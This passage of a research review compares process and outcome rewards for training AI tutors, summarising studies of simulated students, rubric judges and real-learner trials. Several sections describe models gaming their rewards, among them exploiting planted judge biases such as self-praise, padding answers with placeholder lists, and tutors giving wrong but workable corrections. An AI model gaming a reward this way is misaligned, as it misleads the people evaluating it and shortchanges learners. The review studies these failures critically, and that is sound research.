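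The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 may have learned the second shortcut, giving wrong corrections that still work. Its reward didn't penalize a false statement if the student then found a good move. But the fall in accuracy from 75.7% to 71.6% is only three responses out of 74. The three strongest raters saw a larger fall, from 70.0% to 56.7%, which is four responses out of 30. These differences are too small to show that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate, but the training clearly didn't fix the errors.

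The study is reasonable evidence that developers can train a better chess tutor by using StudentSim and the two gates together. It doesn't establish that fidelity or responsiveness caused the improvement. No one learned chess from the tutors, so the study also doesn't show whether the highest-rated tutor would help players most.

### How much real data a varied group needs

If one simulated student is too easy to exploit, a developer might train the tutor with many different ones. The obvious way to create them is to prompt a large model with descriptions of different students. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this reproduces the range of real students in a physics game and in a pharmacy simulation where students practise diagnostic conversations.

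They grouped real students by what they did, such as how much they explored or how many tests they ran, and wrote a profile for each group. In their system, ALPS, a language model plans the next part of a simulated student's session to fit the profile and then chooses individual actions to carry out the plan. They measured how often the simulated sessions resembled real ones, and also coverage, the share of real sessions that had at least one similar simulated session. A separate language model, whose judgements they had checked against people's, assessed whether each session was realistic and fitted its profile.

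These are the results for ALPS in the pharmacy simulation:

| Simulated students | Resemblance to real sessions | Coverage of real sessions | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 76.0% | 9.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 30.7% | 8.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on real sessions | 64.9% | 51.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on another model's examples | 82.2% | 26.0% | 96.1% |

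The prompted GPT-OSS-120B produced sessions that nearly always looked right but represented only about a tenth of the real ones. Its coverage rose to 25.9% when the prompt included different examples of real sessions, about half of what the much smaller Qwen model achieved after training on real data from 140 students. In the last row, the developers had only three real sessions for each profile and used GPT-OSS-120B to generate the rest, which made the sessions more believable but less varied.

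In the physics game, training on real sessions raised ALPS's coverage from 13.5% to 47.7%. A simpler prompted version that chose one action at a time had the highest coverage there, 69.1%, but only 6.9% of its sessions passed the judge. A simulator can therefore have either realism or variety without the other.

In tutor training, low coverage means that some kinds of student never affect the reward. Radmehr and colleagues found evidence that a long list of student profiles doesn't guarantee a representative group. But they didn't train a tutor, and neither learning environment involves ordinary tutoring dialogues, so their results can't show how much higher coverage would improve a tutor. They also didn't test whether the simulated students change realistically after help, which is the property that outcome rewards depend on most.

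PEARL's simulated mathematics students have a similar limit. Chang and colleagues looked for 13 kinds of student behaviour, including frustration and wandering off topic, in their PEARL simulator and in those from MathDial and SocraticLM, another tutoring system. Only PEARL's showed all 13. Human experts shown a real student's reply beside a simulated one identified the real one 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But PEARL's students showed a misconception in only 1.7% of their turns and made a wholly incorrect attempt in 4.5%, so a tutor could get relatively little practice at correcting misunderstandings even after talking to thousands of them.

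### Testing with unseen students

A simpler safeguard is to train with one simulated student and test with another. If a tutor has adapted to the first student's peculiarities, it should do worse with the second. Chang and colleagues tested PEARL this way, giving the original and trained tutors the MathDial and SocraticLM students as well as their own. The scores are averages over the eight dimensions of PEARL's rubric, out of 100:

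| Simulated student | Original tutor | Trained tutor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's own | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The improvement was about as large with the unfamiliar students. This is evidence against one form of overfitting, in which the tutor's new behaviour works only with PEARL's own simulator.

However, these scores measure teaching, not what the students could do afterwards. About half of the improvement with each unfamiliar student came from the metacognition dimension, which rose from 37.2 to 92.0 with the SocraticLM student and from 49.3 to 93.0 with the MathDial student. A tutor can do well on much of this dimension by routinely asking the student to check the answer and then summarizing the method. It can do that with almost any student, so changing the simulator isn't a demanding test.

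The test also seems to use the same judge as the training, since the scores with PEARL's own student are identical to the training judge's and Gemini-3.1-Pro rated both tutors lower. Changing the student therefore shows that the behaviour carries over, but not whether the training judge overrates it.

*ClinTutor-R1* reports a similar test with a wider range of student models. The tutor's average score stayed between 8.15 and 8.43 out of 10 with five student models and with a mixture of them. In a separate check on 100 cases, three judges gave it averages of 8.35, 8.40 and 8.53. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one student model or one judge, but they also measure the quality of the teaching rather than the students' learning.

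The more relevant test for a tutor trained on an outcome reward would be whether an unseen simulated student improves as much as the one used in training. A much smaller gain would suggest that the tutor had learned to repair one model's errors, but similar gains wouldn't rule out shortcuts that work on language models in general. The models Do and colleagues tested all readily corrected themselves after irrelevant feedback, so a tutor that relied on this would probably pass the test with any of them.

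Adak and colleagues recommend validating a simulator for its intended use, since one that is good enough to rank questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating Socratic tutoring. For an outcome reward, developers should compare how simulated and real students respond to the same good, bad and irrelevant help. They should repeat the comparison with the trained tutor's messages, because a simulator that reacts sensibly to an untrained tutor may have weaknesses that appear only after training changes how the tutor talks.

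## Whether either reward avoids teaching that only looks good

A tutor can exploit either a judge or a simulated student. If the judge gives higher scores for questions, praise and invitations to reflect, the tutor can produce more of all three without helping the student any more than before. This superficial teaching is the main risk of a process reward. An outcome reward does not directly credit the appearance of good teaching, but a simulated student may improve in response to tutoring habits that would do little for a human student.

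### How a judge's bias becomes a tutor's habit

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge rewards that doesn't make the answer better, such as a confident tone. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises average bias while average true quality stays the same or falls.

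In GRPO, a bias does harm only if it favours some dialogues over others, but even a tiny one can matter. Suppose eight dialogues teach equally well, but the judge scores the four that contain praise 0.02 higher. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as they would if the difference were 0.5. Real differences in quality would outweigh so small a bias. But once a tutor teaches about equally well in every dialogue, the judge's bias may be the main source of differences in reward.

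To watch this happen, Wang, Hao and colleagues added known biases to a reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time, on general instructions and on health questions. In six of the eight combinations of bias and training data, the total reward kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a benchmark that grades health answers against rubrics, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

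The model began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On general instructions, it started exploiting the bonus for certain words at around step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at around step 478. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the favoured words, and much less likely to contain self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that under ordinary training for quality, any feature that good answers tend to have appears more often, which makes a bias towards that feature easier to discover.

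If the same holds for tutoring, surface features of good teaching, such as guiding questions and encouragement, should be easy to discover because they are more common in good lessons. But the pattern comes from only six runs, and a bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most biases in real judges.

### Judges that credit too much and rubrics that leave things out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

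| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the three checkers before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before medical training, the GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with the checkers on 83% of criteria. By the end of training, about two thirds of the apparent new successes were false, so the judge's scores were a poor measure of what the model had learned.

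The judges' most common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions. A tutoring criterion such as "identifies the student's error and asks a question about it" would be prone to the first mistake, since a tutor might get credit for the question alone.

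A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85, its conciseness by 2.91 and its overall quality by 1.02.

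Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' content explains this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, and lose little if some of it was false or irrelevant. They haven't tested this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each version only once. The checkers could also be biased when they work without a rubric, but language models tend to favour long answers, and that bias would have helped the trained model.

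*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in clinical consultation, averaged over three training runs. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all of them. A judge from the same model family as the training judge found a smaller decline, so developers who evaluate a tutor with such a judge, as PEARL's developers partly did, may underestimate the damage.

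None of these experiments involved tutoring. The models wrote single answers to medical, scientific or general prompts, and their rubrics mostly listed content to include. Tutoring rubrics also list things to avoid, such as giving away the solution, and PEARL's reward includes a penalty for long dialogues, so a tutor might never learn to pad its messages with content. But the same underlying problem can arise whenever the judge makes exploitable mistakes or the rubric has gaps, and a tutoring reward can easily have both flaws.

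There is less evidence from tutoring itself, and it is mixed. The medical tutor in *ClinTutor-R1* softened necessary corrections when its reward favoured a pleasant tone. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded a tutor only for the judges' approval, the simulated student improved less than it did with the untrained tutor, although leaked answers inflated the untrained tutor's result. But experienced teachers preferred PEARL's trained tutor to the original model, so training on a rubric can produce teaching that impresses others besides the judge.

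### Making a rubric harder to game

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to rewarding the same criteria at every step. If a model always earns credit for being "well-organized", it can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary.

Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested on benchmarks outside the training data. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's score for the answers climbed to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, many of the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Greater strictness alone would explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell as GPT-4o-mini's rose.

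Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well on almost any selection.

Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, so the method slowed the gaming without stopping it. The peak scores hardly differed, and stopping training at the peak would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to step 600.

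Finding that moment normally requires a stronger judge, which here cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training teaches the model what the rubric requires. By the time it stopped shrinking, the stronger judges' scores had usually stopped rising, and the two points were within 100 steps of each other in every run.

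Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Tutoring rubrics probably have a lot of overlap. In PEARL's rubric, for example, asking "How do you know?" could raise a tutor's scores for both Socratic guidance and metacognition.

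Dropout would also need an exception for tutoring. The tutor would not be penalized for giving away the solution on any step that left out the criterion against it, so a developer should keep that criterion and factual correctness on every step, perhaps as gates.

Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection and repairs the rubric before training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes other remedies, including judges trained on human annotations and penalties added whenever a new way of gaming the reward appears. In one programming system, the model gets credit for satisfying the rubric only if its code also works. Combined rewards for tutors use the same idea, but a simulated student's test result is much weaker evidence of good teaching than a working program is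 of good code.

### When tidy answers count as good teaching

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, provide evidence from education, though not from tutoring dialogues. They trained Qwen3-4B to respond to requests from teachers of early reading and writing. One reward concerned only the structure of the answer. A judge compared each answer with one by Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave a point each for matching its length, its formatting and how well it followed the teacher's instructions. Another reward came from models trained to score educational qualities such as accuracy, engagement and clear sequencing. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model:

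| Reward | Wins on pedagogical quality | Wins on following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer structure | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Educational scores | 77.7% | 40.5% |
| Both | 81.1% | 68.2% |

Gemini had instructions to ignore format and length when judging pedagogical quality. Even so, the reward for structure produced a gain over an even split about two thirds as large as the gain from the educational scores.

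Gemini may have rated the answers higher because they were tidy, not because they would teach better. But the answers may also have been better, since a clear layout helps a teacher use a lesson plan, and one of the three points rewarded doing what the teacher had asked. No teacher used the materials with a class, so the study can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a model can reach a 68% win rate on "pedagogical quality" without being rewarded for pedagogy.

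The educational scores also had a built-in advantage, because the criteria for the final comparison overlapped with those used in training. With only 73 test tasks, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between 68.2% and 77.7% is uncertain. The fall to 40.5% on following instructions is harder to attribute to chance. The model seemed to teach better while doing less of what teachers had asked for. Garrod and colleagues consider this consistent with training too hard on an imperfect reward, but they didn't establish the cause.

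### Students who don't take up the help

A good question helps little if the student ignores it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, June 2026) examined how often students respond to scaffolding, meaning hints and questions that support them without doing the work for them. GPT-5-mini rated 9,490 chats for how much scaffolding the tutor provided and for "uptake", which is high when the student follows the tutor's lead and low when the student ignores it and steers the chat elsewhere.

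| Chats | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Selected chats with Khan Academy's AI tutor | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| Two university chatbots told to scaffold | 2.4 and 2.9 | 0.36 and 0.30 |
| Two university chatbots not told to scaffold | 1.7 and 1.4 | −0.02 and −0.07 |

Students in the benchmarks were far more cooperative than most students using real chatbots. Simulation doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of the four benchmarks consists of real school students chatting with human tutors, and its uptake was 0.76. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel some obligation to answer a person but can demand the solution from a chatbot without seeming rude. But the chatbot users in the last two rows were also older, and they opened the conversations themselves, whereas the tutor opened them in the benchmarks,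 so the study can't separate these explanations.

A judge that scores only the tutor's message would give a guiding question full marks even if the student replied, "just tell me". A judge that reads the whole dialogue could detect this reply, but only if the simulated student gave it. Developers also can't assume that students will respond well to more scaffolding. Among the chatbots told to scaffold, the correlation between scaffolding and uptake was only 0.35.

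Outcome rewards have the same weakness when the simulated student is cooperative. Macina and colleagues tell their simulated student that it will be tested and that it is best to collaborate with the teacher. Their tutor can therefore learn to question a willing student without learning what to do with an unwilling one.

Rewarding uptake directly wouldn't solve this. A student who has been stuck for hours may be right to ignore another leading question and ask for an explanation. The uptake scores also measure participation rather than learning, and they are approximate, since two human raters agreed with about 79% of them.

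### What the learning gain selected

Macina and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO tutor shifted towards guiding questions and requests for justification, although its reward does not explicitly include either. This makes it a useful test of rewarding simulated students' learning gains. But part of the shift must come from the gates, because they make explanations and supplied answers rarer, which raises the shares of other moves.

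The last column gives a rough correction for this. It shows what each share would have been if all the other moves had simply grown in proportion:

| Move | Before | After | Expected from proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% | |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% | |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Affirmations | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

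The gates directly discourage the first two moves, so their decline is weak evidence about the learning gain's effect. Just over half of the rise in guiding questions could also be a side effect of the gates. But requests for justification grew far more than the freed space can explain. The masked post-test is a plausible reason, since it favours a tutor that gets the student to write out its reasoning.

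The gates and the instructions may have contributed to this increase too. The correctness gate fails a dialogue if a student's mistake remains uncorrected at the end, and asking the student to justify the mistaken step is a safe way to expose the mistake without telling the student the answer. The tutor's training prompt also told it to let the student choose the method and explained that students remember best what they put into their own words, which comes close to recommending requests for justification. Macina and colleagues classified the tutor's moves under a different prompt without this advice, but the tutor may have continued to follow it after training. Training a tutor with the same prompt and gates, but without the reward for learning gains, would show how much that reward added.

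In one of the paper's examples, asking the student a question rather than explaining works especially well. The student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds 2 each time or one that doubles. The untrained model explains the difference and tells the student to check answer B. EDUARDO instead asks what the key difference is, and the student explains it.

In another, less convincing example, the student has to find the next term of 2, 6, ?, where each term is three times the last. EDUARDO asks for the second term, then for the rule stated in the problem, and then what to do to 6. Macina and colleagues present this as the student driving the steps, but each question leaves the student very little to work out. An outcome reward can evidently also produce questions that look better than they are.

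The reward gave no credit for benefits that came after the episode or didn't show up in the test, so independent work disappeared and encouragement stayed rare. One advantage is that the tutor had no reason to learn empty praise, but the reward doesn't distinguish empty praise from praise that keeps a discouraged child working.

### Good timing or a good habit

Asking for justification helps only at the right moment. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces TutorMoments, a benchmark that tests whether a language model gives the right kind of help at the right moment. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked moments when the student needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. The model takes over from the human tutor at one of these moments and writes three messages, with a simulated student replying between them.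 An automatic classifier checks whether the model gave support where the teachers wanted support, pushed for more rigorous thinking where they wanted that, and avoided helping too much.

Under a plain prompt, EDUARDO pushed for rigour in 44% of the moments that called for it, compared with 31% for the same model before training. This improvement is modest, given that EDUARDO asks for justification more than twice as often as it did before training. If each message contained one move and requests for justification fell at random, about 52% of three-message conversations would contain at least one request, so the 44% score is no evidence that EDUARDO has learned when to ask.

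The frontier models did much better once their prompt described the trade-off that the benchmark measures:

| Tutor | Rigour, plain prompt | Rigour, told the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| EDUARDO's base model | 0.31 | 0.60 |

These results could reflect real skill. The prompt doesn't reveal which kind of moment the tutor is in, so the tutor has to judge from the transcript whether the student is ready. Claude also gave support in 98% of the moments that called for it, so it didn't just make everything harder.

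But a tutor could achieve much the same by offering a small hint and asking "why?" in every conversation. The benchmark credits rigour at the moments that call for it but has no separate penalty for rigour at the wrong time. *TutorMoments* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, offers some support for this explanation. Models told about the trade-off often relied on asking students to explain their answers, while human tutors used more varied strategies and were much more likely to let students work alone. Counting how often each model pushes for rigour when the teachers wanted support would help to distinguish judgement about when to push from mere compliance with instructions.

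The human tutors scored only 0.18 for rigour, but this doesn't show that the models teach better. Ai2 explains that the annotators looked specifically for moments when the tutoring could have been improved. The classifier is also less reliable for rigour than for support, and the simulated students learned unnaturally well even though they could see what the real student said next.

### Judging an outcome-trained tutor by a rubric

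The claim that EDUARDO teaches well rests largely on rubrics. TutorMoments credits moves that teachers considered appropriate. Ped-RM, as Zhang and colleagues point out, was trained to prefer scaffolding to giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate whole dialogues, and EDUARDO-27B's rating rose from 4.20 to 4.50 out of 5. However, a dialogue gets full marks only if the tutor presses for justification, so a tutor that does this twice as often will tend to score higher whether or not students learn more.

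This is less of a problem than testing a tutor with the judge used to train it, because the tutor could have learned that judge's particular mistakes. But the agreement between these measures and the learning gain is not independent confirmation, because the same ideas about learning shaped the masked test, the tutor's prompt, the gates and the rubrics. If those ideas are wrong for AI tutors, all the measures could be wrong together.

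Gemini gave dialogues from the full version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor an average rubric score of 3.66. Without the gates, two rules that are themselves a short rubric, the score fell to 2.80. Much of the apparent quality therefore came from those rules. But when both gates remained and the student was tested on the tutored problem instead of a new one, the score fell to 2.72, so the way of measuring learning seems to have mattered about as much as the rules.

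EDUARDO's mix of moves is similar to that of the frontier models given the rubric, but that doesn't show either that people learn most from this style. EDUARDO's distance from those models' average mix was 0.24, the same as its untrained base model's when the prompt included the rubric. Training on learning gains made the recommended style the default, but on this measure, a few sentences of instruction brought the base model just as close to it.

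## What studies of real learners show

A tutor can satisfy expert rubrics and raise a Llama model's test scores without helping a single person learn. Only tests of human learners can settle whether it does, and few studies of tutoring models include one. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their audit by the strongest claim about learners that each study's evidence supports. The last column applies their coding to the 15 studies that trained a tutor:

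| Level | Strongest evidence | All 88 studies | The 15 that trained a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a single response works as intended | 12 | 1 |
| E2 | The teaching is good, according to people or models | 49 | 9 |
| E3 | A real or simulated student then does better or behaves differently | 17 | 4 |
| E4 | Real people learn | 9 | 1 |
| E5 | Real people apply what they learned to new material, or still know it later | 1 | 0 |

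A study at one level also counts towards the levels below it. By this count, 76 studies have at least evidence of teaching quality, 27 have evidence of a downstream effect, and 10 measured human learning. One of those 10 measured transfer or delayed retention.

Researchers who test a judge or a simulated student may never claim that anyone learned anything, so these counts are not failure rates. Of the 34 studies that report some later result for a learner or a task, 29% measured human learning, compared with 11% of the whole corpus. The levels rank claims rather than research quality, and a careful study of teaching quality can be better work than a careless trial. The corpus also leaves out PEARL and most of the studies with real learners described below.

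The ten studies that measured human learning had mixed results. Several found that language-model tutors improve learning, but a tutor called Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged without giving them a significant short-term advantage over reading. The only study at the top level found that immediate success and lasting learning need not occur together.

Of the 15 tutor-training studies, only *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured human learning. It trained a program to choose the order of exercises, not to hold a conversation. Nothing in the corpus therefore shows that training a tutor's dialogue, with either reward, helps people learn more.

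### Whether better-rated teaching goes with better results

Using a process reward means assuming that students do better when the tutor's score goes up. A correlation between scores and students' results is weak evidence for this, because a keen student can raise both.

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose one of 20 teaching prompts for each conversation, depending on the subject and topic. Its reward was a score that GPT-5-mini calculated from 14 yes-or-no features of the conversation. They tested the model in 656 conversations with 359 high-school students on a Dutch tutoring platform. Conversations scored an average of 0.599 when students went on to do exercises the same day, compared with 0.560 when they didn't (p = 0.037).

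However, nine of the 14 features describe the student, such as whether they answered at least two questions or answered mostly correctly. Students who do these things are probably more motivated, so they may be more likely to practise regardless of what the tutor does. The platform's standard prompt also told the tutor to bring up a practice button once the student seemed to understand, so good answers led directly to an invitation to practise.

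The platform randomly assigned students to the trained prompt selector or the standard prompt. Students went on to exercises after 20.8% of conversations with the selector and 19.6% with the standard prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The selector also didn't raise the average score, which was 0.565 with the selector and 0.569 with the standard prompt. The experiment therefore couldn't test how raising the score affects students, and it doesn't show that the score is a bad reward.

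Chang, Hogan and colleagues had seen a clear improvement with simulated students, where the selector scored 0.694 and two fixed prompts scored about 0.64 and 0.65. However, that version of the selector had eight times as much simulated training as the one used with real students. The live selector initially tended to choose a prompt that asks students to explain the topic to the tutor, as it had learned to do in simulation. Conversations with real students scored higher with a supportive, step-by-step prompt (0.622 versus 0.558). The two prompts weren't assigned at random, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the concern that training with simulated students rewards the wrong teaching.

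Khan Academy has better evidence, because it measures teaching and results in the same randomized experiments. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe changes to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. After a student has used Khanmigo during an exercise, they record whether the student gets the next question right without help. LLM judges rate whether the tutor gave away the final answer and whether the student was thinking actively instead of just asking for it. In this table, a dash means that they list no significant change:

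| Change to the tutor | Gives away the answer | Student thinks actively | Next question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer model writes the replies | −97% | – | – |
| The program that checks the mathematics gives less guidance | −86% | −18% | – |
| The tutor knows how well the student has mastered the skill | −55% | – | – |
| The tutor knows about earlier skills, and reviews weak ones with a worked example | – | – | +2.7% |
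| A newer model checks the mathematics | – | +19% | +3.4% |

The three changes that made the tutor give away far fewer answers did not significantly improve students' performance on the next question. Performance did improve significantly with the two changes that had no significant effect on how often the tutor gave away answers. One of those two added worked examples, which a strict rubric might mark down. A developer who chose the versions that gave away the fewest answers would have picked the wrong ones, at least judging by performance on the next question.

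But both improvements are small, and their margins of error (2.5 and 3.4 points) are nearly as large. The experiments could easily have missed a benefit of similar size from withholding answers. The measure also leaves out students who, after using the tutor, stop or ask for help again. A tutor that withholds answers could therefore look worse than it is if it keeps more struggling students working alone, because their mistakes are counted, or better than it is if it leads those students to quit.

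In the last row, active thinking and success on the next question rose together, as supporters of process rewards would expect, but better checking of the mathematics could have caused both. The second row shows that improving on one criterion can lower the score on another. When the tutor gave away fewer answers, the students' thinking score fell, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer.

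Students also adapted to each change that reduced leaks by finding new ways to coax answers out of Khanmigo, which undid part of the improvement. A frozen simulated student can't learn to do this, so a tutor trained with one gets no practice with students who do. Udeshi and colleagues also saw their two main measures, active thinking and success on the next question, improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas. They believe that students who use the platform by choice are more motivated than those whose teachers require it. If so, scores can rise because of who is using the tutor, the same problem that makes the Dutch correlation hard to interpret.

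Teachers and students may also value different things in the same feedback. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied automatic comments on essays in a university English course with nearly 2,000 students. Four experienced teachers rated 581 of the comments against a rubric. Comments that students had liked averaged 4.12 out of 5 and those they had disliked averaged 3.83, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

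Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions capture different things, but their data are too limited to show this convincingly. Students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and fewer than 50 of the reactions were dislikes. Both measures also ranked the three feedback systems in the same order, with the share of likes falling from 95% for the system teachers rated highest to 90% for the one they rated lowest. The study didn't measure whether students' English improved, so it can't show whether teachers' or students' judgement is the better guide to learning.

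An experiment that changes how the tutor teaches and then tests the students avoids most of these problems. Asher and colleagues found that adding a personalized explanation of the student's error to a generic one produced no detectable gain in learning. Neither explanation was reliably better than just showing the correct answer. But when a Socratic tutor guided students to the correct answer after each error, they learned more of the skills they practised and were more interested and less frustrated, even though practice took nearly twice as long.

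This result supports a process reward whose rubric gives credit for working with students until they correct their errors, which helped here, rather than for explaining the errors to them, which didn't. The extra practice time may account for part of the gain, and the result covers practised skills, not transfer to new ones.

### Success with help and success without it

An outcome reward can go wrong if it counts what students achieve while they still have help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some high-school students a plain GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version with safeguards, called GPT Tutor. A control group had neither. All of them then took an exam without AI. The practice results and the 17% fall come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, and the exam result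 for GPT Tutor from PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*:

| Compared with no AI | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | No significant difference |

Students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse on the exam than students with no tutor, and Bastani and colleagues suggest that they used it as a "crutch". A reward based on practice scores would still rate GPT-4 above no tutor. TutorRL's outcome reward has the same weakness, while EDUARDO's masked post-test is closer to the exam.

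The practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly, so assisted success can sometimes show which of two tutors is better. But it is a very poor measure of how much students have learned. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, yet its students did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

The safeguards therefore seem to have prevented harm without helping students learn more than they would have anyway. This fits the argument for combining the two rewards. But the safeguards came from the chatbot's design, not from training on a reward, so the trial is only indirect evidence about either reward.

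The LearnLM trial on the mathematics platform Eedi shows a similar gap between immediate and later success. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the seven-week study of 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. 91 students were randomly assigned to always receive a written hint about their mistake. For the other 74, the platform chose at random each time between a human tutor and LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before the student saw them.

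| Help received | Same question, second attempt | At least one later question in the unit | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, students with a human tutor were 26 percentage points ahead of those with a hint. On a question from the next topic, the lead was 4.5 points. A reward based on the second attempt would therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of tutoring, and it would barely distinguish LearnLM from the human tutors. On the next-topic question, LearnLM's estimated lead over the human tutors was 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This measure is a single multiple-choice question, so it is little evidence of whether students would remember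 the material weeks later.

LearnLM is the only tutor in these trials whose dialogue was trained with a process reward. Its results with real students are encouraging, but they don't show that the reward was responsible. The trial didn't test a version of the model without that training, and LearnLM was also given a description of the misconception behind each wrong answer, which a tutor would normally have to diagnose.

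The trial also tested LearnLM only with a tutor supervising it. The 17 supervising tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. Of the tutors' edits, 20% adjusted the tone and 44% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking Socratic questions after the student had lost patience. A reward for Socratic teaching could easily encourage this fault, and students might have done worse without the tutors' corrections. On the other hand, several tutors said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would underestimate LearnLM's advantage.

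In *Launched*, Eedi calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a larger, longer trial with four conditions. That trial tests how much it helps a tutor to know about the individual student, so it isn't designed to compare rewards either.

### Reinforcement learning for the order of exercises

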